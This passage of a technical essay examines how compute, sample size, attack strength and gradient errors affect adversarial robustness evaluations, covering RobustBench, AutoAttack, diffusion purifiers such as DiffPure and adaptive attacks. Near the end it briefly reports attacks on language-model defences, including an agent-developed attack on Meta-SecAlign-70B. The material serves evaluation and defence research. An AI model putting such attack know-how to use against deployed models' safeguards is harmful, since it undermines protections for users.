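The networks are often large as well. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, by Singh, Croce and Hein, compares robust ImageNet models with roughly 20 to 110 million parameters.

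Larger images also force evaluators to use smaller batches. The GPU must store the intermediate values from every layer for the backward pass, and these take up more memory when the image is larger. Cinà and colleagues cut their batches from 128 images on CIFAR-10 to 32 on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues mostly used 500 on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 200 on ImageNet, even on an NVIDIA H100 with 94 GB of memory. Each image still needs the same number of passes, but the GPU may run less efficiently with smaller batches.

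AutoAttack targets only nine of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, so the number of classes needn't increase the compute it uses, but it never targets the other 990. Xie and colleagues report FAB results for their CIFAR models but not their ImageNet models, perhaps because untargeted FAB would need 1,000 gradients at every step.

Attacks break more of the images on ImageNet models, which reduces the compute needed. These are AutoAttack's counts for five of the ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Each model is named after its defence's first author.

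| Model | Robust accuracy | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz | 53.9% | 5,347 |
| Debenedetti | 46.0% | 4,574 |
| Chen | 45.2% | 4,496 |
| Engstrom | 32.2% | 3,244 |
| Wong | 27.7% | 2,794 |

An ImageNet evaluation can be quicker than one on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on a single Tesla V100 at 1.6 hours for Salman's ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images and 11.8 hours for Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ResNet-18 is a small network with a robust accuracy of only 25.31%, compared with 62.82% for the WideResNet. By the linear relation between passes and robust accuracy, the ImageNet run made about 13 million passes at 0.44 milliseconds each, and the CIFAR-10 run made about 62 million at 0.69 milliseconds each.

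A full ImageNet evaluation takes so much compute because it covers so many images. The validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, has 50,000. Evaluating a model with about 60% robust accuracy takes some 5,900 passes per image, or 295 million for the whole set. That is four times as many as AutoAttack needs for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Pan and colleagues' results. Even if each pass were as fast as on the small ResNet-18, the evaluation would take 36 hours.

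### Testing 5,000 images, or 1,000

Croce and colleagues considered expensive evaluations on all 50,000 images infeasible, so RobustBench uses 5,000. They drew these at random once and published the list, so every model is tested on the same images. The perturbation limit is 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, half the limit for CIFAR-10.

Models on the ImageNet leaderboard may crop and resize the photographs differently. Croce and colleagues treat this as a design choice, like the architecture, and apply the same limit on the change to each pixel value at every resolution. They acknowledge that the attacker's task is therefore not fully comparable across models, since larger inputs give the attacker more values to change. They also found that the same model's accuracy on unaltered images varied by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images, between software versions, so they fixed the versions.

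Cinà and colleagues also use 5,000 images. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images but only 1,000 from ImageNet, and Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 from each dataset.

A subset of 5,000 cuts the compute by a factor of ten and a subset of 1,000 by a factor of 50, but the result then depends on which images happened to be in the sample. If the true share of surviving images is $p$ and the evaluator tests $n$ random images, the standard error is

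$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the standard error is 0.71 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the margin is about 1.4 points. With 1,000 images, the margin is 3.1 points. Even the full validation set has a margin of 0.4 points when used to estimate results for new photographs of the same kind. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

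The models on the leaderboard are often closer together than that. As of May 2026, RobustBench's PyPI page lists 29 defended ImageNet models under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, with robust accuracies from 59.68% down to 25.32%. The median gap between neighbours is 0.85 points. About two-thirds of the 28 gaps are smaller than the margin for 5,000 images, and 25 are smaller than the margin for 1,000. The models in fourth and fifth place, at 58.50% and 58.48%, differ by one image in 5,000.

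### Why the same images help

Those margins apply to one model at a time. They overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better if both are tested on the same images. A sample with too many difficult images lowers both results, and most of that error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other.

Only the images on which the models disagree affect the difference. Let $q$ be the share of images that survive on exactly one of the two models. When the models are close, the standard error of the difference is about

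$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

Suppose two models each have a robust accuracy near 50% and disagree on 10% of the images. Testing both on the same 5,000 images gives a margin of error of 0.9 points for the difference in their accuracy. Testing each on a separate sample of 5,000 would give a margin of 2.0 points, and reducing that to 0.9 would take about five times as many images.

Eleven models on the leaderboard also appear in Xie and colleagues' results, which use a different set of ImageNet images. For nine of these models, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 1.8 to 2.8 points below the leaderboard figure. Comparing a new model's score on one set with an old model's score on the other could therefore easily have shown the wrong model to be more robust. But the gaps between the nine models changed by at most one point, and only one pair changed order. These changes in the gaps are roughly what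 the formula gives if the models disagree on 10% of the images.

The other two models scored nearly the same on both sets. One of them, MixedNUTS, combines two classifiers. It is about a point behind the transformer Swin-L on the leaderboard but a point ahead in Xie and colleagues' results.

On the smaller sample of 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used, scores shifted in the other direction. The models by Wong, Engstrom and Chen scored 1.5, 3.0 and 4.6 points above their leaderboard figures, but their ranking stayed the same. Some of these shifts are larger than sampling error would usually produce, so the preprocessing may also have differed. That is another reason to run both models in the same setup instead of copying a figure from someone else's table.

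### The million-image evaluation

Xie and colleagues went in the opposite direction and tested models on a million images. They started from Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of about three million web images with captions, and built a dataset they call CC1M in three steps:

1. They removed placeholder images saying that a picture was unavailable, which were common because many of the links had expired.
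2. They removed images without meaningful content, such as random icons.
3. They computed a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality for each remaining image, using the numerical description that the image-and-text model CLIP gives it. Unusual values suggest an outlier, so they kept the million images closest to the median.

The images have captions but no ImageNet labels, so nobody can check whether a classifier labels them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore measured what they call relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

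The evaluation used the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) and ordinary cross-entropy PGD, at 100 steps each, on five of the top models on the leaderboard. At two passes per step, each attack made 200 passes per image, which comes to 200 million per model and a billion across all five.

They did not run AutoAttack on the full dataset because they estimated that it would take several months. They report running times of 718 seconds for PMA and 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack, using the transformer Swin-B on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, but don't state how many images these cover. If they cover 10,000, the full million images would take about 20 hours per model with PMA and about 26 days with AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on all five models would then take about four months, which fits their estimate. But PMA would have needed only 0.36 milliseconds per pass. The transformer in Melis and colleagues' ablation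 needed three times as long on a comparable GPU, with much smaller images, so the reported times may cover fewer than 10,000 images, and the true running times for the full dataset may be several times higher.

The models' relative robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on CC1M, and their ranking changed. Xie and colleagues present this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

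A drop of 40 points is too large to be explained by the number of images, though, because the sampling margin with a few thousand ImageNet images is a point or two at most. Xie and colleagues also drew 10,000 random images from CC1M to see how AutoAttack would do, and that comparison settles the question. The table shows their results, apparently for this sample, in percent. The first column is ordinary robust accuracy on ImageNet, and the others are relative robustness.

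| Model | ImageNet, PMA | CC1M sample, PGD | CC1M sample, PMA | CC1M sample, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 58.65 | 29.46 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| Swin-L | 57.35 | 20.66 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.53 | 20.26 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 55.94 | 22.76 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 54.41 | 22.24 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

The 10,000-image sample already shows the whole drop and closely reproduces the difference between the two attacks. PMA gave results 3.34 to 12.06 points lower than PGD on the sample, and 3.56 to 11.86 points lower on the full million images.

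So the drop comes from testing different images. A web picture may show something outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or several things at once. The model still has to choose a class, and if none fits well, the top score may be only slightly higher than the next, which makes the prediction easy to change. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two datasets, and in response they attacked CLIP itself on CC1M, treating the captions of other images in the batch as the wrong answers. PMA was again the strongest attack, but this result is of little use for judging how robust the five ImageNet models are on ordinary photographs.

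The extra images help rank the models on CC1M. On the sample, PMA puts all five within 1.5 points of each other, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. With a million images, the margin is 0.07 points, small enough to separate models that differ by a few tenths of a point. The resulting ranking applies to similar web images and may not match the ranking on ImageNet. Swin-L, for instance, is second on ImageNet and last on the CC1M sample.

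### More images or more passes per image

An evaluator with spare compute can test more images, which reduces sampling error, or attack each image harder, which reduces the number of adversarial examples the attack misses. Sampling error can make the model look more or less robust than it is, but a weak attack always makes it look too robust. Testing more images with the same weak attack doesn't correct this error.

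Xie and colleagues' results on 11 ImageNet models show how large the second error is. The strongest evaluation they ran on all 11 was PMA+, which adds targeted APGD to PMA. Cross-entropy PGD gave a robust accuracy 2.1 to 3.6 points higher than PMA+ on ten of the models and 9.3 points higher on MixedNUTS. The median difference from PMA+ was 0.15 points for PMA alone, with a maximum of 0.43, and 0.06 points for AutoAttack.

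PGD's weakness as an attack causes more error than the 1.4-point margin of a 5,000-image sample, but the error from attack weakness is much smaller with any of the other three evaluations. Switching from PGD to PMA removes most of this error without extra passes, so an evaluator should do that before spending compute on anything else.

The next table shows what 10 million passes would allow for a model with 55% robust accuracy. The pass counts are estimates, and the last column gives the median difference from PMA+ on the 11 models.

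| Attack | Passes per image | Images tested | Sampling margin | Overestimate compared with PMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 50,000 | ±0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| PMA | 200 | 50,000 | ±0.4 points | 0.15 points |
| PMA+ | 1,200 | 8,400 | ±1.1 points | reference |
| AutoAttack | 5,450 | 1,830 | ±2.3 points | 0.06 points |

Running PMA on the whole validation set is the best use of this budget. AutoAttack would lower the overestimate by about a tenth of a point, but its margin of error would be five times as wide.

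Another way to compare the two errors is to ask at what sample size they are equal. If an attack overestimates robust accuracy by $b$, the standard error matches it at

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}.$$

For PGD, with $b = 0.024$, the attack's error exceeds the sampling error once the sample is larger than about 430 images. For PMA, with $b = 0.0015$, that threshold is 110,000 images, more than twice the size of the validation set. Changing the random seed has an even smaller effect. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 with four seeds, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.01 points.

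These figures somewhat understate the weakness of the attacks, because PMA+ also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The gap can also be larger when the test uses a different norm from the training. The Rodriguez-Munoz model was trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.0, its robust accuracy was 15.5% against Scionis and colleagues' 12,000-query ensemble and 20.3% against AutoAttack. On two other models the difference was about four points. Both evaluations used the same 1,000 images, so differences between samples can't explain these gaps. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the results of the two attacks were always within a point of each other.

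Defences that change more than the training can also leave a larger gap. MeanSparse alters the activation functions of an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a stronger attack cut one MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. This 2.18-point drop is more than twice the sampling margin for 10,000 images. The ImageNet table also includes two MeanSparse models.

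An evaluator can balance the two errors by running PMA on all 50,000 validation images and then AutoAttack on a random 1,000 of the survivors. PMA takes 10 million passes and AutoAttack adds at most 9.7 million, for a total of less than 20 million. Running AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images would take about 27 million for the same model.

If AutoAttack breaks three of the 1,000, the evaluator can estimate that about 0.3% of all survivors are breakable and lower the result by 0.17 points. The true correction could be as high as 0.5 points, which is about the sampling margin on the full set. The corrected figure is an estimate and no longer a strict upper bound, so the evaluator should report the uncorrected figure next to it.

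## Which defences are tested thoroughly and which claims go untested

Most of the results so far concern one kind of defence, a deterministic network trained on adversarial examples, because RobustBench admits little else. Croce and colleagues keep three kinds of classifier off the leaderboard:

- Classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they round every pixel to a few levels. An evaluator then needs gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or a smooth function that replaces the rounding in the backward pass. The right replacement depends on the defence, so the attack is hard to standardise.
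- Randomised classifiers. Averaging gradients over many draws often works but not always, and a prediction that changes from run to run calls for a different definition of robust accuracy.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. Computing gradients through the solver is difficult or extremely expensive, and the attacks usually need losses designed by hand.

They argue that such defences often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust. They would rather leave these defences out than publish figures that may be far too high, and they plan to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. Only the third rule has much to do with compute. The other two exist because no single attack works across many designs, which a bigger budget wouldn't change.

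The leaderboards also cover few threat models. In 2021 they included attacks under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, and ordinary image corruptions, which involve no attacker. They left out $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ limits, colour shifts and spatial distortions. The leaderboards test each model on the kind of change its developers trained it to resist, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well it resists other kinds.

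Compute doesn't explain why there is no $\ell_1$ leaderboard, because AutoAttack's highest query count on the held-out models of Scionis and colleagues was lower under $\ell_1$ than under $\ell_\infty$.

The gap matters when comparing trained networks with purification defences. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a purifier of the same name, tested both kinds of defence on CIFAR-10 under three limits (8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 12 for $\ell_1$ and 1 for $\ell_2$). The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The first two defences are networks trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes.

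| Defence | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (adversarial training) | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| Rebuffi (adversarial training) | 88.54 | 64.26 | 12.06 | 32.29 |
| DiffPure (purification) | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM (purification) | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

The trained networks do clearly better than the purifiers under the limit they were trained for and much worse under the other two, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. But the trained networks were tested with AutoAttack, and the purifiers with PGD using averaged gradients. If PGD missed many adversarial examples on the purifiers, their lead under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ is smaller than it looks or doesn't exist.

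### What one attack step costs on a purifier

DiffPure, the best-known purifier, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $z$,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\,z,$$

where $\alpha(t^*)$ shrinks as the noise time $t^*$ grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. On CIFAR-10, $t^* = 0.1$ and each denoising step covers 0.001, so one prediction takes 100 runs of the denoising network.

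An attacker needs the gradient through all of those steps and has to average it over several random draws. With $K$ draws, $T$ denoising steps and $p$ passes per denoising step, one attack step takes

$$C_{\text{step}} = K\,T\,p$$

passes through the denoising network. The classifier adds only a few more.

With 20 draws of 100 denoising steps each, every attack step covers 2,000 denoising steps. *ADBM* attacks DiffPure for 200 steps and gives the total as 400,000 runs of the denoising network per image. That figure counts each denoising step once, but an exact gradient usually takes three passes per denoising step (for memory reasons explained below). The total is then 1.2 million passes per image, over 120 times AutoAttack's maximum on an ordinary classifier. For 512 images, that comes to 614 million passes, while AutoAttack needs about 72 million for all 10,000 test images on the most robust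 CIFAR-10 model in Pan and colleagues' results.

The gap in running time is also large. One experiment in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) took almost ten days on one NVIDIA A100, with 200 attack steps, 20 draws and 30 denoising steps. If that was one run over the paper's usual 512 images, each image took about 28 minutes. AutoAttack, run on an older GPU, took about 41 seconds per image against the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model that Pan and colleagues timed.

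The number of draws is hard to reduce because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is a fifth of the standard deviation between draws, and the noise is normally distributed. A single draw then gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 20 draws lowers this to 19%, and averaging 128 lowers it to about 1%. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times the compute.

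Memory is the other obstacle. The GPU normally keeps the internal values of every denoising step until the backward pass, and in Lee and Kim's set-up 40 GB held only 20 steps. Evaluators have tried four ways around this:

- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) treats the purifier in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged. This needs no gradients from the denoising network.
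- The adjoint method obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process replaces the purifier, during the attack only, with a version that removes the same noise in fewer, longer steps.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each denoising step and reruns that step when its gradient is due. The gradient is exact, but each denoising step now takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

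### How DiffPure's figure fell

The 2022 paper tested DiffPure on only 512 random CIFAR-10 images, citing the large amount of compute required. It used adjoint gradients and the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which runs APGD with two losses and averages the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. With AutoAttack's default of 100 steps per loss, this takes up to 4,000 runs of the purifier per image. The paper also ran the standard version of AutoAttack and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies.

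DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The best network of that size adversarially trained without extra data reached 65.24% on the same images.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* evaluates DiffPure carefully in several respects. It reports that robust accuracy stopped falling at 20 draws and barely changed when the solver's step size shrank by a factor of ten. The test subset was slightly easy, since ten of eleven trained networks scored higher on it than on the leaderboard, by up to three points. That can't account for DiffPure's lead, because the competing networks were tested on the same images.

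Lee and Kim then changed how the attack obtained its gradients. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but only 46.84% with gradients from a surrogate of 20 denoising steps. The surrogate made the attack stronger even though it needs about a fifth as much work per gradient. The lower figure is about 17 points below that of a trained network of the same size.

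A surrogate can also be too short. With ten denoising steps the accuracy was 50.12%, and with four it was 62.93%.

*ADBM* attacked DiffPure again in 2024, with exact gradients from checkpointing. Its comparison of successive evaluations, in percent, also includes one by Chen and colleagues from 2023:

| Evaluation | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early purifier attack | BPDA | 81.40 |
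| DiffPure's developers | Adjoint | 71.29 |
| Chen | Exact, with fewer steps or draws | 53.52 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 51.13 |
| ADBM, 200 steps, 20 draws | Exact | 45.83 |
| ADBM, 200 steps, 40 draws | Exact | 45.64 |
| ADBM, 400 steps, 20 draws | Exact | 46.16 |

The rows mix two sizes of classifier, so small differences mean little, but the large differences show roughly how much each change contributed. Moving from adjoint to exact gradients lowered the figure by about 18 points, and giving the exact attack enough steps and draws lowered it by about another 8. Doubling the steps or the draws after that changed nothing.

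The figure has since fallen further. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found mistakes in the earlier checkpointing code. For instance, a widely used solver library rounds the time values, so the backward pass could query the denoising network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Some purifiers also steer the denoising by comparing the result with the original image, and earlier code ignored the gradient through that comparison.

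With both problems fixed and up to 128 draws per step, they report robust accuracy below 17.19%. This count is stricter than the table's because an image is considered broken if any one of several purifications fails.

Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack did much better than in earlier work, even with one purification per image. That complicates Lee and Kim's advice to use PGD instead, which they based on AutoAttack leaving DiffPure at 63.60% accuracy. Faulty gradients may have caused part of that gap, and another part probably arose because AutoAttack counts a single chance misclassification as a success.

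Researchers also disagree about averaging. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that gradients from different draws can conflict, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable. They report good results within 10 to 30 steps instead of the usual 200. Kassis and colleagues reply that such refinements weaken the attack, and that ordinary gradients work better once the code is correct. If either side is right, evaluators used much of their compute for testing purifiers before 2024 on attacks with a basic flaw.

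### Budgets since then

Du and colleagues have removed one obstacle with a method that computes exact gradients in the same amount of memory however many denoising steps the purifier has. The method doesn't reduce the number of steps, though, and many recent evaluations are still small.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a new purifier on only 512 images from each of four datasets, citing the compute cost, as DiffPure's developers did four years earlier. Each sample gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The paper also notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of purifiers, but uses it with full gradients to keep the results comparable with those for trained networks.

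*NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim in using 200 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) uses 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and takes its gradients from a one-step approximation of the purifier. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attacks 240 speech clips using BPDA. DiffPure appeared about 35 points more robust under BPDA than under exact gradients.

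The table compares how often each attack runs the purifier on one input. It doesn't count the denoising steps inside each run.

| Evaluation | Attack steps | Draws | Purifier runs per input | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers | 2 × 100 | 20 | 4,000 | Adjoint |
| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | Surrogate |
| ADBM | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | Exact |
| Lee and Kim, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 400 | Surrogate |
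| TARO | 20 | 20 | 400 | One-step approximation |
| Audio purification | 20 | 8 | 160 | BPDA |

The first three rows have the same budget, yet their results for DiffPure differ by up to 25 points.

### How much does cost explain?

There is good evidence that limited compute restricts some evaluations. The clearest case is ImageNet, where Lee and Kim cut the attack to a tenth of its usual length and could fit only ten denoising steps in memory. Their improved purifier scored 42.15% there, against 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, under the full-length attack, the same purifier was about ten points behind. The claim that purification beats adversarial training on ImageNet therefore rests on the weaker of the two attacks.

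*ADBM* omits some tests because they would take too much compute. It uses a 100-class subset of ImageNet instead of the full dataset, and it leaves out a classifier built directly from a diffusion model, which needs hundreds to thousands of times as much compute per prediction as purification does.

*Keep It Real* used about 2,000 GPU hours on an attack that trains a network to imitate a purifier, then stopped because it required too much compute. A second attack, which computed exact gradients through a purifier with only nine steps, took two days on two A100s. This came to 96 GPU hours for 64 images, or 1.5 GPU hours per image.

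Testing a purifier under a second norm also takes a lot of compute, for the same reason. The whole attack has to be repeated, and few images drop out early if the purifier is robust or the evaluator needs repeated checks. The DiffPure paper reports tests under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits on CIFAR-10 but only under $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet.

Some of this computation comes from design choices that add no robustness. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 denoising steps, 42.16% with five and 41.41% with one. Using fewer steps lowered its accuracy without an attack by less than two points. Five steps also make the defence far easier to test, because the attack needs 20,000 runs of the denoising network per image instead of 400,000. *ADBM* describes the smaller number as comparable with AutoAttack.

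Several other failures had little to do with compute. An earlier purifier, ADP, takes at most eight steps, so Lee and Kim could compute its full gradient directly. Its robust accuracy fell from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48% with the full gradient. DISCO, which restores each pixel with a small network instead of a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to 0.00% under the standard AutoAttack with full gradients, a test its developers could have run.

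SODEF, another defence that isn't based on diffusion, scored 57.76% with adjoint gradients. With full gradients it scored 49.28%, lower than the 53.69% that the classifier it was meant to protect scored on its own. DiffPure also lowered robust accuracy, from 69.03% to 58.24%, when Lee and Kim put it in front of an adversarially trained network, a combination that DiffPure's developers had recommended.

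### Thirteen defences broken by hand

The strongest evidence against the compute-cost explanation predates diffusion purifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose the defences to cover a range of ideas, not because they expected them to fail. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

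Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Such tests were almost unknown in 2017, and about a third of defences had them in 2018. But many developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. They conclude that the problem is method rather than a lack of tools. Typical fixes were attacking the whole defence instead of one part, finding the one component that mattered, and replacing a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to misclassification.

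The paper sorts its thirteen attacks by the kind of change that made them work, which indirectly indicates how many needed a lot of compute. Only five included a different way of optimising the loss, such as more steps, more restarts or a gradient-free attack, which is where extra compute would mostly come in. The other eight depended on changes to what the attack targeted or maximised. The measure is indirect because an attack on a randomised defence needs many draws whatever else changes.

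The k-winners network is one of the five, and earlier results allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to attack it. The RobustBench team used Square Attack with 30 restarts on it, which takes up to 150,000 forward passes per image. If about 200 of 1,000 images survive to that stage, the total is up to 30 million passes, or about three GPU hours at the speed Melis and colleagues measured for a similar network.

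So perhaps none of the thirteen defences needed more compute to test than an ordinary research group has. But the sample contains no diffusion purifiers, so it can't show how often a lack of compute prevents thorough testing when each prediction takes 100 passes.

### Compute, expertise and code

The table sorts some of these claims by what stood in the way of a proper test.

| Claim | Main obstacle | Result of a better test |
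|---|---|---|
| DISCO keeps 47.18% | Expert effort | 0.00% |
| ADP keeps 66.91% | Expert effort | 33.48% |
| DiffPure keeps 70.64% | Memory, then expert effort | 46.84% or lower |
| Purification beats adversarial training on ImageNet | Compute | Not yet known |
| ADBM works on the full ImageNet | Compute | Not yet known |
| A diffusion model is itself a robust classifier | Compute | Not compared in *ADBM* |

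Researchers have now tested most of the claims that had gone unchecked for lack of expert effort, because one capable group could correct them within a normal budget. Claims that need more compute than researchers have remain untested for longer.

The audio paper leaves out a purifier called WavePurifier because each evaluation of it takes three diffusion passes. Attacking 80 clips instead of 240 would have allowed it to be tested with about the same compute. The result would have been less precise, but still more useful than no result.

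An evaluator can check whether the compute budget was too small by doubling the steps and draws on a few inputs. If robust accuracy falls, it was. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the evaluation is sound, however. DiffPure's developers increased the draws until robust accuracy stopped changing, but the result was still more than 20 points too high because the gradients were poor. *ADBM* passed the same check with better gradients, and Kassis and colleagues later found errors in the earlier code.

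Missing code seems to be a smaller problem, at least at the leading conferences. All thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr and colleagues studied had published their code or supplied it on request, although this wasn't a condition for selection. RobustBench's 2021 library had more than 80 models, while its leaderboards had more than 120 evaluations, so perhaps a third of the entries weren't available there to retest.

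Code also has to run, and outdated software was enough to stop the language-model agents that Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested. Shared code can spread mistakes too, as happened with the rounding error in the solver library.

RobustML, an older site, listed defence developers' claims and relied on volunteers to test them. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every entry in their own benchmark, partly because, they say, volunteers didn't submit evaluations to RobustML often enough. Automated search can do only some of this work.

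### Defences for language models

Defences for language models face the same problem with larger networks. By the earlier $4ND$ estimate, one forward and one backward pass through a model with 7 billion parameters take about 28 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens. Adding a purifier multiplies this work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that clean images of web-shop pages before a model of this size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads them. Its gradient method is sound because the attack uses exact gradients through every denoising step, but the checks are small in scale.

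Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding one 100-step restart lowered accuracy on 20 pages by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another. The interval for the 15-point drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points, so the size of the error is very uncertain, but the original attack had clearly stopped too soon. A second check on ten pages raised the perturbation limit to 128/255. A change that large can turn any image plain grey, yet accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Unless the attack could alter only part of the page or the model often guessed correctly, the attack was still failing to find perturbations that would have worked.

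Here too, a thorough test sometimes needs a better attack rather than a larger budget. The attack that *Claudini*'s agent developed on small models outperformed existing attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, even after those attacks had been tuned automatically.

### What a paper should report

A robust accuracy is hard to judge without the budget behind it. "PGD with 20 draws" could mean 400 runs of the purifier per image or 4,000, with gradients that are exact or nearly useless. The details that changed the results above suggest what a paper should state:

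- The number of inputs, how the evaluators chose them, and whether every defence in the comparison faced the same ones.
- The attack's steps, restarts and draws, along with the number of internal steps in the defence and in the version that the attack differentiates.
- How the attack obtains its gradients, and which parts of the defence it approximates or skips.
- The forward and backward passes per input, listed separately and including any that checkpointing repeats.
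- The GPU hours, with the GPU model, memory and batch size, and separately the hours spent on developing or tuning the attack.
- The number of fresh draws that decide whether an altered input counts as broken.
- The effect of doubling the steps and the draws on a small sample, and the accuracy under a limit so large that every defence should fail.
- Any defence, dataset or norm that the evaluators left out because of cost, with an estimate of what including it would have taken.

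The first four items fit into a sentence or two. For *ADBM*'s attack on the original DiffPure, they would be 512 random images, 200 steps, 20 draws, and 100 denoising steps with exact gradients computed by checkpointing. This comes to about 800,000 forward and 400,000 backward passes per image.

Evaluators should also publish the altered images, because checking an attack takes far less compute than running it. Classifying each of the 512 images 50 times with DiffPure takes about 2.6 million forward passes, less than half a percent of the 614 million that the attack needed. This check can confirm only the attack's successes. To test whether the images it failed to break are robust, other researchers need the code for both the defence and the attack, so that they can continue from where the first evaluation stopped.
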